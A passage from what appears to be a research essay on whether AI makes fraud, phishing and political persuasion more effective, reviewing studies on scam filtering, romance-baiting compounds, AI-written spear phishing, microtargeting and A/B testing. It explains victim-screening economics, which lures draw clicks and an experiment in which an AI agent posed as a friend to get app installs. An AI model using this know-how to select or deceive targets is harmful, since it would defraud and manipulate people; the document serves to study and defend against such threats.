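A larger test of the usual kind would not solve the problem. Of 1,000 participants, about ten would have replied to the gang, and the researchers could not tell which ten, because everyone in the study is paid to answer. To measure the effect on people who would reply, the researchers would have to send an unsolicited message first and then run the experiment only on those who responded.

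### Why an implausible opening can pay

For decades, people have received emails from strangers offering a share of a hidden West African fortune. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) found that 51% of the emails in an online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. By then, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" as a search to anyone who typed "Nigeria". It seems odd that scammers who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes don't name a different country.

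Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by the effort each stage takes. Sending the email takes almost none, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person later realises it is a scam. An opening that most people find ridiculous puts these people off at the start and leaves the few who are likely to send money. This is *filtering*, which means dropping people who seem unlikely to pay so that effort goes to those who remain.

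The argument has a simple mathematical form. Herley calls a target viable if the fraudster would succeed in getting money out of them. Pursuing someone costs *C* if they turn out not to be viable, and brings a net gain of *G* if they are. It is worth pursuing a person if

chance that they are viable × *G* > chance that they are not × *C*

Pursuing everyone therefore pays only if the viable share of the population is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). If 1% are viable, *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

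A fraudster who can roughly rank people by how promising they look can do better by pursuing only the best prospects. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the fraudster ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population are viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. If only 1% are viable, those shares fall to 34% and 1.3%. Making viable people ten times rarer therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24, because the fraudster also pursues a smaller share of the viable people who remain.

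The sender of the Nigerian email doesn't have to do this ranking, because the recipients sort themselves by whether they reply. Herley expects that a more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but would make less money. A persuasion test would rank the Nigerian email near the bottom because it convinces very few people. If Herley is right, ranking opening messages by their average effect can place a less profitable message above a more profitable one.

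Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy an easy, familiar format and mostly fail, while a few emails with other stories bring in more money. The criticism is fair, because Herley shows that an implausible opening can be profitable, but not that it is, or that fraudsters choose it for this reason. The more general point, that it is worth dropping people early when follow-up is costly, does not depend on the Nigerian case.

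The model also suggests that AI could increase fraud without being more persuasive than a human fraudster. If AI cut the cost of pursuing each person by 90% in the example where 1% are viable, the same calculation implies that the fraudster would do best to pursue about 82% of viable people instead of 34%. The number of victims would more than double, and the share of non-viable people pursued would rise from 1.3% to about 18%. The fraudster would also have less reason to put sceptics off, so opening messages might become more believable. A laboratory comparison of AI and human persuaders would not detect these changes, because it measures how well each conversation works, not how many conversations a fraudster can afford.

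### Inside a romance-baiting operation

In romance-baiting, a stranger builds a friendship or romance with someone by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run much of this fraud from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims who face violence if they miss their quotas.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had been low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had held more senior or specialised roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the region, so the sample probably over-represents people who had got out. They also interviewed five victims of the fraud.

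The researchers divide the fraud into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers and learn about the jobs, families, daily routines and investing experience of those who answer. One trafficking survivor said that, based on these details, "the team will decide if we continue with that person".

That decision depends on money and on how easy the person seems to manipulate. Workers infer wealth from someone's job, lifestyle or assets. Signs that someone may be easy to manipulate include loneliness, eagerness for company, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep expressing doubts or don't warm to them. In the formula's terms, responsiveness indicates a high *r*, low scepticism a high *d* and wealth a high *L*, so the people who remain are likely to be high on all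 three.

Unlike the Nigerian email, this filtering takes labour and continues after the first contact. If someone passes the initial screening but becomes doubtful in the second week, the syndicate can still drop them before the most labour-intensive part of the work. The continued contact also gives the syndicate far more information than a single reply would.

In the Line stage, workers message the target every day, build trust and gradually bring up investing. They follow scripts that include answers to common objections, and one survivor described mostly copying and pasting. Team leaders and managers revise the scripts. Some managers have also begun collecting AI prompts that worked well and sharing them with staff, so a lesson from one conversation can improve many others.

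In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on these first two stages. Gressel and colleagues give this figure in their abstract as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over, but other operations may divide the work differently.

The evidence on AI comes from the 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards. All of them said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the conversation so far. Fewer than 35% described attempts at further automation, such as having one worker use AI to hold several conversations at once.

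Translation may matter more than any gain in persuasiveness, because it lets a syndicate approach people whose languages its workers don't speak. This raises *N*, but a persuasion test in one language wouldn't measure that increase.

None of the interviewees reported AI running the whole Line stage by itself. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than pay-per-use models. But Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids on the compounds to push syndicates towards automation.

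In every account, humans handled the Sinker stage, when the syndicate takes the money. Workers pass the target to senior specialists, who have to improvise, notice hesitation and respond to resistance. The specialists also manage the fake investment platform and the money laundering. Syndicates don't hand this stage over to AI partly because few targets get this far, so automation would save little labour, while one mistake could waste weeks of work and lose a payment of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

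### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could carry out the Line stage. They told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, as part of a study on how relationships form online. One of the two was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants were to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real fraudsters' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each tried to get the participant to install a harmless phone app.

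According to the paper, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. Participants also trusted the AI more and felt more connected to it, and one called it "a very good listener".

Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages correspond to about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's. Each participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people agreed to both. On a standard test for paired answers, the difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The difference in trust is better supported, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 0.7% of the time.

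The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have installed the productivity app because it sounded more useful. If the AI had recommended the puzzle game to half the participants and the productivity app to the other half, the effect of the app could have been separated from the effect of who recommended it.

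The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real fraudsters have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, perhaps because it was more attentive or just more available. Either would be an advantage for a syndicate, but in this study the difference may partly reflect how much effort the human partners put in.

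Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, citing a lack of time or interest. Fraudsters also lose targets who lose interest, so excluding these dropouts makes both success rates higher than they would be in practice. If all ten count as refusals, about 31% complied with the AI and 13% with the human.

So the trial is reasonable evidence that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people realising what it was. It is much weaker evidence about fraud losses, because participants had agreed to get to know strangers and nobody asked them for money. The trial could also understate what an AI would achieve with selected targets, because the researchers had not screened participants for wealth, loneliness or a lack of scepticism, as a syndicate would.

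### Phishing tests on volunteers

Researchers have much more field evidence on *phishing*, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or do something else unsafe. *Spear phishing* is the personalised kind. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their staff as training and record who clicks, which lets researchers measure behaviour in ordinary inboxes.

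Filtering matters less here at first, because following up a click takes the attacker almost no effort, so the attacker has little reason to put anyone off. The average click rate is therefore closer to what the attacker wants to maximise than the average reply rate is in romance-baiting, though a click is not itself a loss.

For the best-known test of AI phishing, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers then sent each of them one of four kinds of phishing email.

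A generic spam email got clicks from 12% of its recipients. An email written by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error around 54% is roughly 20 points either way.

The experiment therefore found no advantage for AI over skilled people. Good emails did much better than a generic one, but the researchers had toned down the generic email until email programs would accept it. The good emails also suited their audience unusually well. The human experts' message, for example, invited students to apply for research jobs. AI mainly changed the cost of producing the emails. Each AI email cost about four cents, whereas the researchers needed 34 minutes to gather the same kind of information and write a personal email by hand.

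These rates could be too low as well as too high. Only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

Click rates among volunteers also vary a lot between experiments. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 volunteers emails about a Starbucks gift card. This time the generic email got clicks from 19–28% of recipients, one written by GPT-4 got 30–44%, and one written by people using a set of rules for deception got 69–79%. AI may really have improved between the two experiments, but the emails and participants changed too.

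In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written. The emails had four levels of detail about the worker, from the name of their workplace to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Participants found details convincing if they fitted their work, and suspicious if they were wrong or vague.

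Everyone in that survey knew that the emails were phishing, and Francia and colleagues state that they did not measure real clicks. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that a security warning cut clicks on a real phishing email from 48.9% to 37.2% among people who had opened it, but had a stronger effect on people who were only playing a role. A survey can help explain why an email seems believable, but its percentages do not predict how people will respond to real emails.

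### Phishing tests on staff

The largest field test of personalised AI phishing took place at a German university, TU Braunschweig. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent one email to each of 7,741 employees as part of the university's usual security training. For the personalised emails, AI models searched for public information about the recipient, summarised it and used it to write a message. Staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, but not exactly when.

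About 10% of the people who got a personalised AI-written email clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate.

This overstates the effect of personalisation because the groups contained different people. The AI could write personalised emails only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

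| Type of email | Clicks, staff without public information | Clicks, staff with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.0% | 3.3–6.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.2% | 5.6–7.6% |
| Personalised by AI | None sent | 6.3–12.7% |
| Personalised by a person | None sent | 24.2% |

The ranges cover three subgroups of staff with different amounts of public information about them. Among staff with some public information, slightly under 6% clicked on a generic email, so personalisation nearly doubled the click rate. That is still a large effect for about three cents per email.

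Staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to click. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 12.7% for those with the least. When the AI had more material, it tended to paraphrase it and drift from the recipient's actual work, which may have made the emails less convincing. Staff with the most public information may also have been more careful, but their click rate on generic emails was only slightly lower than that of other staff.

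The human-written personal emails were the most effective, although they went to only 99 people and one security researcher wrote them all. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost about 30 cents per click. An attacker who wants as many clicks as possible would choose the AI, even though the human would correctly score higher on a persuasion test.

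The test may have underestimated what attackers can achieve, because the staff had been trained and the researchers used fairly small models they could run themselves. But the university also made sure its spam filter let the emails through. An earlier field experiment, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), also compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails on roughly 9,000 employees of another university. Czybik and colleagues describe the two kinds as about equally effective there.

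A higher click rate does not necessarily raise harm in proportion. If an attacker needs only one employee to click to break into an organisation, the risk of a break-in is the chance that at least one does. Among ten employees who decide independently, increasing the click rate from 4% to 10% raises that chance from 34% to 65%. Among 100 employees, the chance is already 98% at a 4% click rate, so a higher rate can add little.

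The choice of story, or *lure*, can make a much bigger difference than personalisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees of a health care organisation in San Diego. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, compared with 7.6% for one about enrolling for benefits and 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. The last two differed widely even though both were about staff benefits. The training the researchers were evaluating lowered click rates by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

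A single click rate therefore can't show how vulnerable an organisation is or how dangerous a model is. The choice of lure could make a strong model look harmless or almost any writer look dangerous. A fair comparison between AI and human writers needs many lures, or at least the same ones for both.

In the study by Ho and colleagues, 9.7% of staff clicked on a phishing email in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth. If the same people had fallen for phishing each time, the total could not have risen much above 31%, the click rate for the most effective email. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, it would have reached about 65%, judging by the published rates. The actual total is much closer to 65%, so susceptibility seems to depend a great deal on the message and the moment.

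An attacker who sends phishing emails doesn't need to know in advance who is susceptible. If the attacker sends different lures over several months, many people will eventually receive one that suits them, yet most of these people would appear safe in an experiment that sent each person one email. This probably applies less to romance-baiting, because people can click on a notice about holidays in a moment of inattention, but sending their savings to a stranger takes many decisions over several weeks.

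### How 54% became a field figure

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal and makes clear that they come from 101 volunteers. Other publications have repeated the click rate without mentioning this.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives click rates of 54% for phishing emails that AI produces automatically and 12% for ordinary ones, according to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding and colleagues published the same three numbers in 2024, and their factor of 50 was an economic estimate, not a measurement of profits.

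A Microsoft summary lists the 54% click rate among statistics on current threats, next to bots' share of the 15.9 billion account-creation attempts the company monitored. A reader would naturally assume that the click rate also came from monitoring real attacks.

The figure also appears in an academic review of AI phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, revised in August 2026. The review attributes rates of up to 54% to "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12% to traditional campaigns. It presents these rates as findings from industry reports, alongside estimates of real financial losses.

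PC Gamer's headline contrasts AI phishing with human phishing, which misdescribes even the experiment, because the human experts' emails also got a 54% click rate. That is more than five times the rate for personalised AI emails in the field at TU Braunschweig. Different lures or models could explain part of that difference, so it does not show that volunteers are five times as easy to fool. But an employer who took 54% as normal would see a 10% click rate among its own staff as a great success, when it may only mean that the test used an ordinary email.

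## Political targeting: matching the message to the person

Personal details nearly doubled the click rate of AI phishing emails at TU Braunschweig. Political campaigns hope for a similar gain from *microtargeting*, using data about each person to choose which message to send them. The practice became notorious after the 2016 American election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target adverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) think the firm probably exaggerated its success, but they worry that AI makes the method far cheaper because a language model can rewrite one advert for any kind of voter.

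### How much targeting can add

A campaign that doesn't target can still test its messages and send everyone the one that works best on average. The fair measure of targeting is therefore

gain from targeting = average effect when each person gets the message best for them − average effect of the best single message for everyone

Suppose half the voters are young and half are old. Message A moves young voters by 6 points and old voters by 2, while message B moves young voters by 3 and old voters by 4. If everyone gets the same message, A averages 4 points and B averages 3.5. If the young get A and the old get B, the average is 5, one point more than sending A to everyone.

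Matching helps only if different messages work best on different people. If B moved old voters by just 1 point, A would be best for everybody and matching would add nothing, even though young voters are much easier to persuade. The campaign could still benefit from contacting only young voters, much as fraudsters benefit from screening their victims, but it would send them all the same message.

By this definition the gain can't be negative, but a real campaign has to guess which message suits whom. If it always guessed wrong in the example, the average effect would be 2.5 points. Sending everyone A would give 4 points, so the campaign has to guess right more than 60% of the time to do better.

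The example also shows how a study can overstate the benefit of targeting. Matched messages are twice as effective as mismatched ones (5 points against 2.5), but only 25% more effective than the best single message. No campaign would send mismatched messages on purpose, so a comparison with them is a poor measure of what a campaign would gain from targeting.

### Adverts chosen from test results

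Some of the best evidence for targeting comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video adverts about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a model on the responses. In a new experiment with more than 5,000 people, some saw the advert the model picked for them, some saw the one that had done best overall, and others saw one at random.

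The targeted adverts were 70% more effective than the best single advert. Targeting by one trait, such as party, was enough to get this gain, and using up to four traits added nothing. This is consistent with targeting being effective, but gives little support to the claim that targeting by more traits works better.

The gain also depended on the issue. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Velez and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen adverts moved opinion on basic income, whereas views on immigration shifted clearly only with targeting. The ratio for immigration may therefore be large partly because the best single message had little effect.

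In a further test, the campaign could also choose which issue to raise with each person. Targeting then did slightly worse than showing everyone the best video.

### Messages that AI writes for one person

Tappin and colleagues chose from finished adverts. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) instead had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for individual readers, in an experiment with more than 8,000 people. Some messages drew on up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, while others used false details or no personal details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

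| Issue | No details | True details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The average difference between generic and personalised messages could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the generic messages were clearly more persuasive. Messages personalised to one trait were about as persuasive as those personalised to nine.

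The NATO result shows why the choice of comparison matters. GPT-4's messages were most persuasive when written without any information about the reader. Messages written with true details about the reader beat those written with false ones by nearly five points, so researchers who compared only those two would have concluded that personalisation worked.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce everyone in a group to a stereotype. The best argument for a policy may also depend little on the reader's age or party. Tappin's result probably also differs because his team's model had learned from thousands of measured responses, whereas GPT-4 had no such data to work from. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that other methods could find an advantage from targeting.

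Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or school teaching. All the approaches tested moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and messages tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs did about as well as generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as the 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments.

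Personalisation did slightly better in experiments with real donations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let participants divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading an appeal for each. Humans or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals, and the personalised ones drew on the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but in the second they raised 13.7% of the bonus per appeal, compared with 11.1% for generic ones.

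The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize, which may have made their personal appeals better. But the AI appeals were the same in both experiments, and the gain, about a quarter of a cent at these stakes, did not differ significantly between human and AI writers.

### When a study measures only ratings

Much of the evidence for matching messages to personality comes from studies that did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Simchon and colleagues showed British participants ten political adverts and asked them to rate how persuasive each one seemed from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked whether ratings were higher when an advert suited the participant's openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty.

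Ratings were slightly higher for better-matched adverts. The effect was smaller when ChatGPT had rewritten the adverts to suit people high or low in openness, and with the older GPT-3 it was not quite statistically significant. Tom Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners are bad at judging how an advert will affect people unlike themselves, so they probably miss much of the variation in how well adverts work. If so, a campaign with a weak advert might gain more from replacing it than from personalising it.

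Simchon and colleagues nevertheless estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They simulated ratings and counted someone as persuaded if the rating crossed the middle of the scale. The result is a count of people who find an advert fairly convincing, and it shouldn't be used to estimate votes. They defend the use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find messages and their attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

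In the donation study by Caffier and colleagues, readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalised appeals almost identically (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7), but personalised appeals raised more money overall. Ratings can therefore fail to show a gain in persuasion as well as exaggerate one.

Stated willingness to pay is a little closer to behaviour, but is still hypothetical. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an AI-written advert aimed at extraverts. This shows that the advert suits extraverts better than introverts, but not that extraverts would pay more after seeing it than after seeing the best general advert.

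The advantage such studies find may be hard to remove by warning people. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political adverts in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. The matched adverts kept their advantage despite the warnings.

### Personality-matched adverts on Facebook

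The best-known field evidence is about shopping. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers inferred it from their "Likes". People who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

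One campaign advertised a beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women, and another advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. In both, each audience saw adverts written for its own personality type and adverts written for the opposite type. The table gives purchases or app installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Product | Audience | Matching advert | Mismatched advert |
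|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app | High openness | 478 | 537 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | 956 | 415 |

Matz and colleagues report that adverts matched to the person brought 54% more purchases and 31% more installs than mismatched adverts. The gain from targeting, however, is the improvement over showing everyone whichever single advert works better overall.

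Assuming equal audiences, about 13.6 women in 100,000 would have bought something if the retailer had shown both audiences the adverts for introverts, compared with 15.1 with matching. This gain of about 11% is small enough to be due to chance.

Matching adverts to personality brought no gain for the crossword app. The advert for people low in openness did best with both audiences, and showing it to everyone would have produced roughly 746 installs per 100,000, compared with 717 for matching. These results show that people respond differently to different adverts, but they are weak evidence that a company would sell more by matching adverts to personality.

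The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that Matz and colleagues had identified as introverted. Their tailored advert led to about 15% more installs than the company's standard one. The campaign used only one advert of each kind, so the tailored one may have done better because it was better written, although they offer evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a published reply. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to adverts, so the people who saw a matching advert may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one.

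Such differences arise easily on an advertising platform. An advertiser chooses a broad audience, but the platform's algorithm decides who within it sees each advert, usually by predicting who will respond. Two adverts with the same intended audience can therefore reach different people. The marketing researchers Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz call this *divergent delivery*.

Suppose that two adverts are equally good, and that half the audience are keen shoppers who click 10% of the time, while the other half click 2% of the time. If the algorithm shows the first advert to a group that is 70% keen shoppers and the second to a group that is 30% keen shoppers, their click rates will be 7.6% and 4.4%. The first advert's click rate is over 70% higher only because more of its viewers are keen shoppers. Even an A/B test on the platform may not solve this problem, because the platform may split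 users at random between the two adverts and then choose different kinds of people within each half.

In the crossword campaign, the matching advert reached 18,210 users low in openness, while the mismatched one reached only 8,926. Delivery may have been uneven, with the two adverts reaching different kinds of people, but the unequal numbers do not prove this.

Divergent delivery, in which a platform's algorithm shows different adverts to different kinds of people, prevents a scientist comparing adverts from telling whether one worked better because of its message or its audience. The advertiser still benefits from both. Laboratory evaluations assign messages at random, which removes the algorithm's contribution, so they can understate a platform's persuasive effect even if they measure the message's effect perfectly.

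### How much campaigns change votes

Across 49 field experiments in American general elections, campaign contact such as visits, calls and mail had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people supported. There were two exceptions. Contact long before election day had some effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters, which suggests that choosing the right audience may matter more than tailoring the message.

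Political adverts can have small effects even when researchers make sure people see them. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in survey experiments. On average, an advert moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) describes small and uniform effects as the consistent finding of political science. If an advert affects everyone about equally, there is little to gain from targeting it.

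Online advertising has not proved much more effective. In the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta and a group of academics removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. They detected no effect on turnout, donations or how people felt about the candidates. However, the experiment covered only the end of a polarised and heavily reported campaign, and users could still see political adverts elsewhere.

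When an advert has a small effect, matching it to the person can add only a little. If an untargeted advert shifts vote choice by 0.7 percentage points and targeting increases that effect by 70%, as in the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, targeting adds about half a point. That gain would be worth having in a close election, but most field experiments are too small to detect it.

The small gains from matching in the laboratory are consistent with the small effects in the field, but this doesn't count as a successful prediction, because effects in the field would probably have been small whether or not matching worked. The large field experiments compared voters who got a campaign's messages with voters who did not. They did not randomly assign voters to either matched messages or the best general one, so they don't directly estimate the gain from matching.

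### Richer data

The traits used in most of these experiments, such as age and party, are a crude guide to what would persuade a particular person. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded to two different messages, so they estimate which message works best for a group. If the best message varies within groups, someone with better data could gain more from targeting than the experiments suggest.

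Whether more data would help in practice is unclear. Tappin and colleagues found that extra traits added nothing, as did Hackenburg and Margetts. But in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which used messages to steer people towards efficient light bulbs, targeting worked better with the 20 most useful traits than with the top ten. Targeting on 20 traits cut average energy intensity from 1.88 with the best single message to 1.84, while targeting on ten cut it only from 1.87 to 1.86. A political campaign would find it harder to learn from such data. As David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News, a shop sees what people buy, but a campaign rarely finds out whether an advert changed someone's vote.

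A chatbot that remembers its users could collect much more personal data than a survey. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

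Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a separate test. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, though the gap narrowed over the week. The version with memory had no stored information on the first day, so the initial gap probably came from its instructions to personalise rather than from the data.

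Over the five days, the rate at which people shared personal information rose faster with the version that had memory than with the others. This result was exploratory, but a persuader could use such information later. Also, the chatbot was giving advice rather than promoting a political view, so the experiment can't show how well a chatbot could persuade someone who had been talking to it for months.

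### Getting people to vote, or to stay at home

Targeting can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump. For eight months before the 2020 election, the campaign showed adverts to voters chosen at random from a pool of 2 million in five battleground states. It considered the voters in this pool persuadable and not very well informed about politics.

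The adverts had no detectable effect on average turnout. But turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. If those estimates are right, in a group of a million people split evenly between the two sides, the adverts would add 2,000 voters on Biden's side and remove 1,500 on Trump's. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, so the true difference could be close to zero. Still, measuring only average turnout would have missed it, as would asking people which candidate they preferred.

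The fit between message and audience may matter in a similar way. In an experiment on 871,479 Texans before the 2018 midterm elections, Facebook adverts about political issues had no overall effect on turnout. Adverts about abortion rights and women's healthcare raised turnout by 1.66 percentage points in competitive districts, mostly among women, while adverts on three other issues had no effect. The increase could be due to chance, because the experiment compared many combinations of issue, district and sex. Only about 35% of the people the campaign tried to reach saw the adverts, probably because Facebook favoured showing them to people it expected to respond.

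The most alarming estimate comes from *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026), a study of adverts meant to stop people from voting. The researchers recorded the online adverts that 10,441 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who voted. Undisclosed groups had aimed messages such as "Boycott the Election" mainly at non-white people in majority non-white counties of battleground states. The groups also used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a targeting keyword.

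Kim and colleagues associate exposure to these adverts with 1.9% lower turnout, which they equate with 4.7 million votes. They report that among the non-white voters whom the groups targeted most, turnout was 14.2% lower than among comparison voters.

These figures are much less reliable than those from randomised experiments. The groups chose whom to target and the platforms chose who saw the adverts, so the people who saw them may already have been less likely to vote. The total of 4.7 million is 1.9% of all American adults, so it is correct only if 1.9% is the average across all of them, including those who never saw such an advert. An effect that large would be surprising, given that eight months of advertising in 2020 moved turnout by less than half a point in either direction.

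The targeting is much better established than its effect, because Kim and colleagues recorded who received the adverts. As with fraud, the average effect in a representative sample would be a poor guide to the harm, because the people behind such an advert want to discourage only the other side's voters.

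## Testing many messages and keeping the best

Microtargeting has to beat the best single message a campaign could send to everyone. Campaigns and companies look for that message by testing several and keeping the one that does best. In an *A/B test*, software shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond.

### How an A/B test works

Writers at Upworthy, a news site famous for its headlines, made several "packages" for each article, each combining a headline with an image. The site's software picked a package at random for each visit and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the results on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one package, usually the winner, or wrote new ones and tested again.

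Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the results of 32,487 of these A/B tests from 2013 to 2015. The tests had about five packages each and covered 538 million visits. None had a control group, because the editors only wanted to know which package was best. Tests without a control group rank messages but don't measure how much any of them changes people compared with no message.

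In 22% of the tests, a technical fault probably caused the site to show everyone the same package for a while, then switch to the next. Matias (2024) reports that published findings from the archive held up when researchers excluded those tests. One of those findings was that negative words in headlines attract more clicks.

Advertisers can run similar tests with a platform's own tools. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers tested ten banners with Facebook's A/B tool to find the best for their main experiment. Click-through rates ranged from 0.12% to 0.25%, although some of the difference may come from Facebook showing the banners to different kinds of people.

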